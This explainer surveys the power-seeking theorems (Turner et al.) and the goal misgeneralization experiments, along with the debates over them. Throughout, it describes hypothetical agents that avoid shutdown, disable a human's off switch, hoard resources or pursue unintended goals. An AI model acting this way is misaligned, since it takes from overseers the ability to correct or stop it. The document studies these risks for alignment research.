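# Power-seeking theorems and goal misgeneralization experiments of 2021

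## The two questions behind the research

The power-seeking theorems and the goal misgeneralization experiments belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Both took their best-known form in 2021. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied optimal behaviour and proved that in certain environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. The experiments examined trained behaviour instead. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) described game-playing agents that stayed skilful in new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

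This work addresses two questions that people had argued over informally for years. The first is whether capable agents with very different goals would all find power useful. The second is whether an agent trained on the right reward ends up with the right goal. A person could worry about either question without worrying about the other.

### Reinforcement learning in one example

Both papers belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The agent might be an office robot standing in a hall with two doors. One door leads to a storeroom and locks permanently behind the robot. The other leads to a corridor, from which the robot can reach a kitchen or an office and stay there for any length of time.

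Each place is a state and each move is an action. States, actions and the probabilities of moving between states make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. The storeroom is a terminal state because the robot can never leave it. Researchers often use terminal states to represent shutdown.

A reward function assigns a number to each state. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each time step in the kitchen, 0.6 for each in the storeroom, and 0 anywhere else. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward. The discount rate, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward received after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^*t*. The storeroom rewards start after one step, so their discounted total is 0.6γ/(1−γ). The kitchen rewards start after two, for a total of γ²/(1−γ). At γ = 0.5 these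 totals are 0.6 and 0.5, so the optimal policy sends the agent to the storeroom. At γ = 0.9 they are 5.4 and 8.1, so it sends the agent to the kitchen. The two totals are equal at γ = 0.6, and above that the kitchen is the better choice.

Nobody can calculate the optimal policy for a large environment. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to make behaviour that earned reward more likely. The resulting learned policy may be far from optimal. Turner's theorems concern optimal policies, while the experiments study learned ones, and much of the later dispute over the theorems is about this difference.

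### Instrumental convergence and the 2019 dispute

If the robot's reward is changed to 1 for reaching the office and 0 for the kitchen, a far-sighted robot still starts by entering the corridor. The two goals share only this useful first move. Instrumental convergence extends the idea to a much larger scale. It is the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as survival and resources.

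The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless their designers took great care. His example, from a March 2008 talk that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will treat shutdown as a very bad outcome and try to prevent it. It will also try to get more computing power and energy, because these would help it play. And it will try to keep its goal from being changed, because a future version with a different goal would not serve its present goal. Omohundro thought the argument applied to any sufficiently powerful system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers.

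The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five convergent aims: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's thinking, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive.

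Bostrom also qualified the thesis in several ways. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. One that lacks efficient technology, or that faces rivals who reached the resources first, may find extra resources not worth the effort. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular body, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal. Where the thesis applies, it predicts an agent's intermediate aims but not how the agent will act on them.

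Other researchers thought the idea projected human psychology onto machines. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that intelligence is only a means to reach a goal, and that people associate it with dominance because the two went together in our primate history. Orangutans are intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador also argued that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection.

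An argument followed on Facebook, and the text survives in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied with a toy MDP. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the environment has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The optimal policy presses the button, with no instinct or emotion anywhere in the model. (The "however small" needs a free button. If pressing it costs one time step and γ is 0.99, a one-off switch-off risk below 1 percent is not worth the delay.)

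LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He also said designers would build safeguards into the objective and add new ones as problems surfaced. Leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes, he said, and "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Zador objected to the word "optimal". He argued that outside the toy world, killing people invites retaliation, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a forcefield around its off switch. He compared the plan to kill people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a correct solution but not the natural one.

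Russell seems right on the narrow point. An agent that avoids shutdown only because shutdown would keep it from fetching the coffee needs no survival instinct, so its lack of an evolutionary history doesn't matter. Bostrom had also given a reason in 2012 to doubt that an agent would stop once it finished its task. An agent whose goal is 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to keep checking the count, if nothing penalized that. Zador's point about the forcefield supports Russell's concern more than it rebuts it, since a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes Russell wanted to avoid.

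But a single toy world proves only that power-seeking can be optimal, not how often it is. Zador guessed that the scenarios in which killing everyone is the best strategy were "close to a set of measure 0", a vanishingly small share, and nobody in the thread had a way to check this. Turner and colleagues, who cite LeCun and Zador among the sceptics, asked a version of the question that could be settled mathematically: for what share of reward functions is it optimal to seek power, and in which environments?

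### Why a correct reward can leave the goal open

When LeCun spoke of safeguards, he assumed that a machine's objective is whatever its designers wrote down. He argued in the thread that controlling AI would be easier than controlling people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), published three months before his article, had given a reason to doubt this. Designers choose the reward, and a training algorithm then selects networks by how well their behaviour scores, but no step writes a goal into the network.

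Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. If every door in training is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and more training in the same mazes will not change that. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a door, or it might go just as skilfully to a red object. The reward function was correct, but the training mazes gave no way to tell which aim the agent had learned.

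Hubinger and colleagues add a subtler case, in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later and the agent earns reward when the lamp is on. Here the training data do show that the reward is for the light, because it arrives when the lamp turns on. But an agent that seeks button presses behaves identically to one that seeks the lamp being on, so a process that selects on behaviour alone cannot distinguish them.

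One reason to expect training to produce the wrong goal is that many goals fit the training data and only one of them is intended. A proxy goal, which merely went together with the intended goal in training, may also be simpler or take less computation. Human evolution is the usual example. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet people care about food, friends and comfort. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later before it had a reason to avoid one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy will not survive close scrutiny. The number of goals that fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because training does not pick among them at random. According to Koch and colleagues, the outcome depends mostly on the learner's inductive biases, meaning which of the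 fitting solutions its design and training favour.

The 2019 group chose not to include experiments in their paper. They expected the problem mainly in more advanced systems, and they thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network had an internal objective at all. The 2021 group avoided this difficulty by looking only at behaviour. They trained an agent in CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level, and then moved the coin.

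### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent stays competent out of distribution (in situations that differ systematically from its training) but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, the office robot's owner might want it in the kitchen and correctly reward it for being there, but the kitchen might be at the east end of the corridor in every training building. The robot is then moved to a building with the office at the east end. If it walks smoothly to the office and stays there, its goal has misgeneralized. If it bumps into walls, that is a capability generalization failure, the ordinary way for a learned system to fail somewhere new.

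Reward misspecification is a mistake in the reward itself. For example, a robot's owner wants coffee but rewards the robot for time spent in the kitchen as a proxy. The robot can then stand by the sink all day and earn the full reward without making coffee. You can usually distinguish this problem from goal misgeneralization by the score. Koch and colleagues note that a misspecified reward leads to bad behaviour with a high score, whereas a misgeneralized goal leads to a low score on the reward used in training. The distinction is less clear when designers choose a proxy reward that works in training but fails afterwards, because the behaviour can then look much the same.

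The main subject of the 2019 paper is mesa-optimization, in which a learned model runs its own search, comparing possible actions or plans against an objective represented inside it. Such a model is called a mesa-optimizer. Useful behaviour alone does not make a model a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Inner alignment is their term for the problem of matching a model's internal objective to the training objective. Outer alignment is the older problem of getting the training objective to match what people want.

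A goal can misgeneralize in an agent that does no internal search. A robot that has learned only to go east, for example, will still end up in the wrong room. Koch and colleagues therefore attribute a goal to an agent whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and they say explicitly that they neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization. Conversely, a model might search for ways to achieve the right objective but choose bad means, as when a prediction system makes its own forecasts come true. Under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, the two problems may be the same, which is one reason the group preferred a term that does not depend on any notion of optimization.

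### How the two papers developed

Turner first posted the paper with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli in December 2019. The early theorems generally assumed that the rewards of different states were drawn independently from one probability distribution, which describes most real tasks poorly. In 2021 they rewrote the paper with broader theorems that relied on symmetries in the environment instead of this assumption. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and they last revised the preprint in January 2023.

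The experiments began at AI Safety Camp, whose organisers brought the researchers together. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey posted the first preprint in May 2021 and used Evan Hubinger's term "objective robustness" for what they were studying. Shah, a co-author of the power-seeking paper, then proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the group adopted it, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. The paper came out at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and David Krueger. Krueger had joined after the first preprint and proposed the formal definition in the final version. Laurent Orseau ran one of the added experiments but joined too late to be on the conference's author list.

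### One argument for AI risk

The two papers address different steps of one argument. Training may instil a goal that nobody intended, even when the reward is right. Many goals, including unintended ones, may make it useful to gain power and avoid shutdown. A capable agent with the wrong goal would then have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Each step is less alarming without the other. Designers could switch off and retrain an agent that had a wrong goal but no reason to resist. And if they could reliably instil the goal they chose, LeCun's answer of built-in safeguards would look sensible even if power were useful for most goals.

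Koch and colleagues connected the two lines of research in the 2021 preprint. They called an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective more dangerous than an incompetent one, and cited Turner's work for the claim that under most reward functions the optimal policy will try to avoid shutdown. The theorems support a narrower claim, because the proofs need environments with particular symmetries, and a trained agent need not be optimal for any simple goal. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might come to seek power. They expect their arguments to apply to learned policies "at least" conceptually, but leave it to others to show this.

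## What "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves

The theorems rest on a counting argument. If an agent can do more after one action than after another, the first action is optimal for more reward functions. To make that precise, Turner and colleagues had to define what an agent "can do", how to measure power, and what "most reward functions" means when there are infinitely many.

### Options as visit distributions

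The office robot again has to choose between the storeroom and the corridor. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the kitchen and the office now also lock behind it.

Every policy determines how much time the robot spends in each place. A visit distribution lists those times, with later steps discounted by γ. At γ = 0.9, going into the storeroom gives 1 for the hall and 9 for the storeroom (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). Going to the kitchen gives 1 for the hall, 0.9 for the corridor and 8.1 for the kitchen. Each list adds up to 1/(1−γ), here 10, because the robot is in exactly one place at every step.

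You calculate a policy's value by multiplying each entry in its list by the reward for that place and adding the results. The reward function determines which list is best, but the available lists depend only on the building's layout. The set of lists available from a state can therefore formally represent the agent's options there without specifying a reward function. Inside the storeroom, only one list is available because the robot can do nothing but sit.

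The proofs leave out "dominated" options, which no reward function makes strictly better than every other option. Suppose a robot can stay in either of two rooms or walk back and forth between them forever. Walking forever is dominated because the robot could do at least as well by staying in whichever room gives more reward.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, POWER, starts from the optimal value V*(s), the largest total discounted reward an agent can get from state s under a given reward function R. They average this over a probability distribution of reward functions, with two corrections:

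POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and collects that reward whatever it does next. Total reward usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front converts it to an average reward per future step. It does this by dividing by γ/(1−γ), which is the sum of the discount weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … from the next step onwards.

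The paper works this out for a small environment with a shutdown state and two other regions. In the right-hand region, the agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. In the left-hand region, it can stay in only one of the two states, and the other sends it straight back. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

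At shutdown the agent receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. In the right-hand region the agent picks the better of two states and stays there. The larger of two random rewards averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3. POWER at the left-hand state where the agent can stay is between these values. On the next step the agent can take the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the step after that it must return to where it started, where the reward averages 1/2, and then it chooses again. Weighting the two kinds of step by the discount rate gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

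If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore loses almost no POWER by moving between such states, and the large changes come from moves that it can't easily undo.

The theory defines "power-seeking" by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. An agent that merely stays switched on seeks power in this sense, compared with one that shuts itself down, so the term means something much milder here than in ordinary English.

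An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, roughly counts how many states an agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is an arbitrary choice, and they give an example where the answer depends on whether it is odd or even. POWER assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy for any goal. By this measure, anyone choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. An appendix therefore gives a version that uses only the policies an agent knows. For an agent with five possible end states and the same random rewards as before, POWER in this version is 1/2 if the agent acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. The main theorems use the original version.

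### What "most" means

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward function gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for anything else, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. So the claim that shutdown means low power might just reflect a convenient choice of distribution over reward functions. The 2019 version, which used independent rewards, was open to this objection.

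The 2021 version gets around the problem with orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all the versions you get by reshuffling which states have which rewards. Suppose the robot's three final rooms have rewards 3, 2 and 1, and that it is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are six ways to hand out the rewards:

| Storeroom | Kitchen | Office | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
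| 3 | 2 | 1 | Storeroom |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Storeroom |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Corridor |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Corridor |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Corridor |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Corridor |

Four of the six favour the corridor. (A full orbit also reshuffles the rewards of the hall and the corridor. With five different rewards there are 120 arrangements, and they split 80 to 40, the same proportion.)

In the paper, an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly satisfy it as strictly break it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split counts. But the condition must hold whichever reward function you start from. The definition also works for someone unsure of an agent's goal, because their beliefs form a probability distribution over reward functions, and you can reshuffle a distribution in the same way as a single reward function.

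The proof uses one swap. Suppose that region B contains a relabelled copy of region A, and take a reward function under which the agent does better in A. Now exchange the rewards of A's states with those of their counterparts in B. Everything A used to offer is now available in B, so B is worth at least as much as A was before. Meanwhile A is worth only what the copy inside B was worth, and that can't have been more than B as a whole. In short:

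A after ≤ B before < A before ≤ B after

After the swap, the reward function favours B. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions can't turn into the same one. Each reward function that favours A therefore has its own counterpart that favours B, and those that favour A can't be a majority in any orbit.

### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 applies this to a choice between two actions. If the visit distributions available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after the other, then the action with more options tends to be optimal and to seek more POWER, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The claim about POWER also requires that the agent can't return to the state where it made the choice after taking the action with fewer options. The claim about optimality requires that, from that state, the agent can reach the states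 that follow either action only by taking one of the two actions.

In a September 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gave an everyday example. Before doing your shopping, you can call a friend to ask for a lift, or call them and say "I hate you, get out of my life." After the first call, you can do anything you could have done after the second, and you also have the option of a lift.

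Turner called the requirement "delicate". The copy has to be exact, including the timing, and the robot's building doesn't meet this requirement because the storeroom is one step away and the kitchen is two. An impatient robot may prefer the storeroom even when the kitchen gives more reward, as it did earlier at γ = 0.5. The paper's small environment has the same problem with shutdown, so the proposition covers the choice between left and right but not the choice between shutdown and either of them.

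The proposition gives no ranking when neither set of options contains a copy of the other, which is often the case. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves, in a more general framework, that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face.

### Average reward, shutdown and Pac-Man

The timing problem disappears if the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. A finite delay then doesn't change the average, which depends only on the agent's long-run behavior, such as staying in one state forever or spending half its time in each of two states.

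Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these patterns, where one contains a relabelled copy of the other and any other patterns worth considering use none of the same states. For most reward functions, the best pattern is at least as likely to lie in the larger set as in the smaller one. By Corollary 6.14, if there are at least two states where the agent could stay forever, average-reward agents tend to end up somewhere other than any given one of them.

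The same argument applies to states other than shutdown. The robot's kitchen is the best room under two arrangements, and one of the other two rooms is best under the remaining four. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot idling in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that the robot tends not to stay on that spot for ever, but it may well pass over it. An agent can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so if it is going to end up elsewhere, it has to avoid that state altogether. This is why optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

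One of the paper's examples is Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a "game over" screen that shows the final position, and the game stays there. If the player goes any other way, they can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules but replace its scoring with any possible reward function. For most reward functions, it is optimal not to go left. Someone could reward the agent for dying to that ghost, but swapping this reward with that of a later ending produces a reward function for which the agent should stay alive.

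Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, challenged this example by asking what would happen if the game showed the same blank "game over" screen however the player died. Turner agreed that average-reward agents would then have no particular tendency to stay alive, since every game would end in the same state. He suggested considering agents with γ slightly below 1 instead, because their return also depends on what happens before the game ends. This seems to me a real limitation of the corollary, because the result depends on how finely the modeller distinguishes between endings.

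### When power is a detour

Optimal policies don't always seek POWER, even though POWER is calculated from optimal value. In an example from an appendix, one move leads to a position with three lasting options, and another leads straight to a position with only two of the same three. With uniform random rewards and γ = 1, the POWER of the two positions is 3/4 and 2/3 respectively. But the move towards more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the more direct move is better whenever the best option is one of the two that both positions offer.

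On the podcast, Turner gave the analogy of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. The person could take an extra step to get an upgrade that adds the missing spot. The upgrade would increase the person's power, but getting it would waste time for most destinations.

The two measures can rank actions differently because POWER averages how much reward an agent can get, while "optimal for most" only counts the reward functions for which an action is optimal. A few large gains can raise the average without changing the majority. But when two actions lead to entirely separate sets of final outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends to be both optimal and higher in POWER. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

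### From half to three quarters

The 2021 theorems guarantee their result for only half of each orbit, and the authors left open whether a richer environment would guarantee more. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that it does. Most of the paper extends the argument to agents that aren't optimal, but an appendix shows that under average-reward optimality, in the small environment with the two regions, at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

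The extra strength comes from using several swaps instead of one. In the robot's building, any arrangement that gives the storeroom the highest reward can be turned into two different arrangements that favour the corridor, by swapping the storeroom's reward with the kitchen's or with the office's. The ratio is therefore two to one, so two thirds of the arrangements favour the corridor, as in the table. The paper's small environment has three states besides shutdown where the agent can stay, so the ratio there is three to one. With n alternatives the guaranteed share is n/(n+1), which Turner had announced as a "scaling law" in a 2021 post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. A thousand alternatives to shutdown would give 99.9 percent.

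Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately. Filan's question matters even more for a number like this, because the bound depends on the ratio of shutdown states to alternatives. Two shutdown states and two thousand alternatives give the same bound as one and a thousand. But if a modeller describes survival in fine detail and lumps every kind of shutdown together, the share of reward functions that favour survival goes up, even though the situation hasn't changed.

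### What the paper leaves open

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is far from real AI systems. The proofs assume optimal policies and a finite environment that the agent observes completely, whereas in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. Theorem 6.13 also requires an exact match between regions, which irregular randomness can break, and they leave "almost similar" regions to later work.

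The shutdown result also holds only at γ = 1. POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues did not prove that the result about which actions are optimal extends below γ = 1 in the same way.

The definition of "most" gives every reshuffled version of a reward function the same weight, but designers don't choose among those versions at random. An owner who wants the robot in the storeroom at night will put the reward there, even though most other arrangements would send the robot down the corridor. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that people are likelier to specify some versions than others, but argues that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people write reward functions,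 which the theorems don't cover.

Turner said on AXRP that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk. It has still been influential. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later power-seeking theorems build on its model, though he argues that the theorems don't establish what is required to argue for catastrophe.

The most alarming statement in the paper is Turner and colleagues' conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Their theorems include no other agents with their own goals, and they say they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking POWER takes power away from others. In October 2022, *Summary of the sequence*, an overview of follow-up experiments, noted that the definition of POWER had still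 not been extended to multi-agent reinforcement learning.

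## The debate over what the theorems say about real AI systems

Critics of the power-seeking theorems mostly accept the proofs but question whether results about most reshuffled versions of a reward function are very relevant to the AI systems people build. Turner came to share some of their doubts.

### How to count states

In 2021 Ofer, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, objected that POWER depends on arbitrary choices about how to describe the environment. Ofer's example was a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, any two situations with different histories become different states, even if they are otherwise identical. The environment then becomes a tree that branches the same way everywhere, and all states have equal POWER if their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution.

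The office robot can show why. Suppose it has two buttons and logs which one it presses each time. Also suppose it can keep pressing them in the locked storeroom, where they do nothing. After ten more presses, there are 1,024 possible logs, whichever door it took. If every log can have its own reward, the storeroom leads to as many different futures as the corridor.

Turner replied in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* that modellers can't choose the states freely. Once designers have settled the form of an agent's observations, such as a game screen, and its set of actions, the way the environment works determines the rest of the model. Treating Pac-Man's "game over" screen as 5 googolplex different states makes a false claim about what the agent observes. If the claim were true, Turner said, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die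 immediately.

Another commenter answered that this just moves the arbitrary choice to the design of the agent. Turner agreed that there could be several reasonable designs, but said that a prediction about a particular agent has to use that agent's design. Ofer agreed that the blog argument doesn't work where an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment. The argument therefore doesn't overturn the shutdown result, provided that the log stops when the robot does.

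Ofer described a sales chatbot whose state is the full text of a conversation, including anything the chatbot writes after the customer has closed the window. Turner agreed that POWER is constant in this model and that the model contains no instrumental convergence. Ofer still thought that a capable enough chatbot, rewarded for the customer's payments, might find a message that let it seize control of computers. Turner replied that this would be true of one reward function, while instrumental convergence is about most reward functions. Ofer did not think that a uniform draw from all possible reward functions was relevant to real systems, because simpler ones should get more weight.

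In 2026 Thorstad used the same weakness to make the theorem favour harmless behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. The states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour entering it. Suppose the storeroom in the robot's building opens onto 98 connected closets, and the kitchen and the office are still the only other places to end up. For a robot that cares only about its long-run average reward, 98 percent of the arrangements favour the storeroom.

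Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would realize that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, and the argument about shutdown also fails.

Turner's reply to Ofer commits him to the first option, at least for optimal policies. If an agent can tell the Dreamland states apart, and its reward function is drawn uniformly from all possible assignments of rewards to them, it should usually enter Dreamland. But nobody expects a real agent to care about the difference between one sheep and another. The example therefore weakens the inference from "most reward functions" to "most agents we might build" much more than it weakens the theorem.

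Ofer also pointed out that randomness can eliminate the exact copies the theorem requires. Suppose Pac-Man's ghosts move at random. Walking into the nearest ghost leads to one particular final screen with certainty. A player who survives can't guarantee any particular final screen, because it will show where the ghosts happened to be. The options after surviving then contain no exact copy of the option of dying now, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner responded by asking whether agents would really stop tending to stay alive because someone had added irregular randomness to the game. They probably wouldn't, but this reply relies on common sense, and the theorems were supposed to provide a stronger argument than that.

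### Imperfect agents and the role of reward

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had made a more basic criticism in an early online exchange with Turner. He said that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power, so studying it could mislead people about systems that can exist. As an example, he said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, was not going to take over the world. He also argued that the goals agents learn may be very different from the space of reward functions. For example, if neural networks were good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan, training on almost any reward would produce agents without convergent instrumental goals.

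Turner defended optimal policies as a simplified starting point. He said he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him checkmate in two moves. Similarly, he argued, people can already see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent isn't shut down, so a superintelligent agent would see it too. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about imperfect skill, but it doesn't address the objection about goals, because it depends on the agent trying to maximize something like a randomly chosen reward function.

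Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that ignoring him had made Turner's work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems were informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

He also changed his mind about reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward shapes an agent, but that the agent need not want it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any thoughts about the button. It may even have a reason not to press it, because doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that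 cares about button presses, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin. Turner was still relying on instrumental convergence, but he applied it to a learned goal instead of the reward function.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner objected that the conditions of these proofs don't hold in practice, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. He later specified that his essay was about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment. He conceded that training on many different tasks might reinforce an interest in reward, since the tasks have reward in common. He also acknowledged that he had not analysed agents that start out as language models.

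How much a particular model seeks reward is an empirical question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing models' beliefs in contrasting ways.

In May 2023, Turner added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his original post about the theorems. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". If he is even partly right, the share of trained agents that will avoid shutdown is not the same as the share of reward functions for which avoiding it is optimal.

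### Retargetability

By then Turner had a version of the theorem that did not assume optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli start with any procedure whose decisions depend on a parameter, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if reshuffling the parameter in some fixed way turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. The counting then works as it did for optimal agents. If n such reshufflings never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A.

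One of Turner's examples is a satisficer, an agent that picks at random from all the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose the three final rooms in the robot's building have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the robot accepts any room worth at least 2. In four of the six arrangements, the storeroom and one of the rooms off the corridor qualify, and the robot is equally likely to choose either. In the other two, only the rooms off the corridor qualify. On average across the six arrangements, the robot takes the corridor two thirds of the time, as often as a robot that always chose the best room. Satisficing therefore doesn't remove this tendency, even though it looks like a way to make an agent less extreme.

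The result also covers agents that choose the worst outcome, agents that merely choose better outcomes more often, and any other agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of its options. It doesn't cover an agent that always does the same thing, and it doesn't mean that an agent acting at random seeks power. If Pac-Man moves at random, he soon dies. But if he picks a final screen at random and is skilful enough to get there, he will usually have to survive first, because most final screens come later in the game.

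Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to learning with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of deadly traps. They imagine rewarding an agent for the items it holds at step 1,000. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the reward can make it end up anywhere else. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it still stays in the first room, where there is only a key, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for the sword. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword.

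This suggests that better training methods are more retargetable, and that the tendency to seek power should therefore grow as AI improves. Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect because they could not yet learn to stop people from switching them off, not because they lacked an incentive to do so.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" acknowledges that the step from Atari to real AI systems is speculative. It assumes that different rewards instil different internal goals, and that reshuffling the rewards reshuffles those goals in roughly the same way. Turner pointed out that a system trained to imitate people can't be retargeted with a utility function, because it is biased towards what people do. Language models are first trained to imitate text, so it is an open question how retargetable later reinforcement learning makes them.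 Turner suggested investigating such questions by training agents in simulated environments with many different reward functions and seeing how easily their behaviour changes.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took training into account more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. Their approach fits Turner's later view better, since the agent's goal can differ from the reward function. The result still relies on an assumption about which of the consistent goals the agent is likely to learn.

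### Which goals are likely

Thorstad attacks that kind of assumption. He argues that an agent pursues the values it has, not reshuffled versions of them. If an agent wants to be shut down, we can't predict what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements of its values would make it resist. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values.

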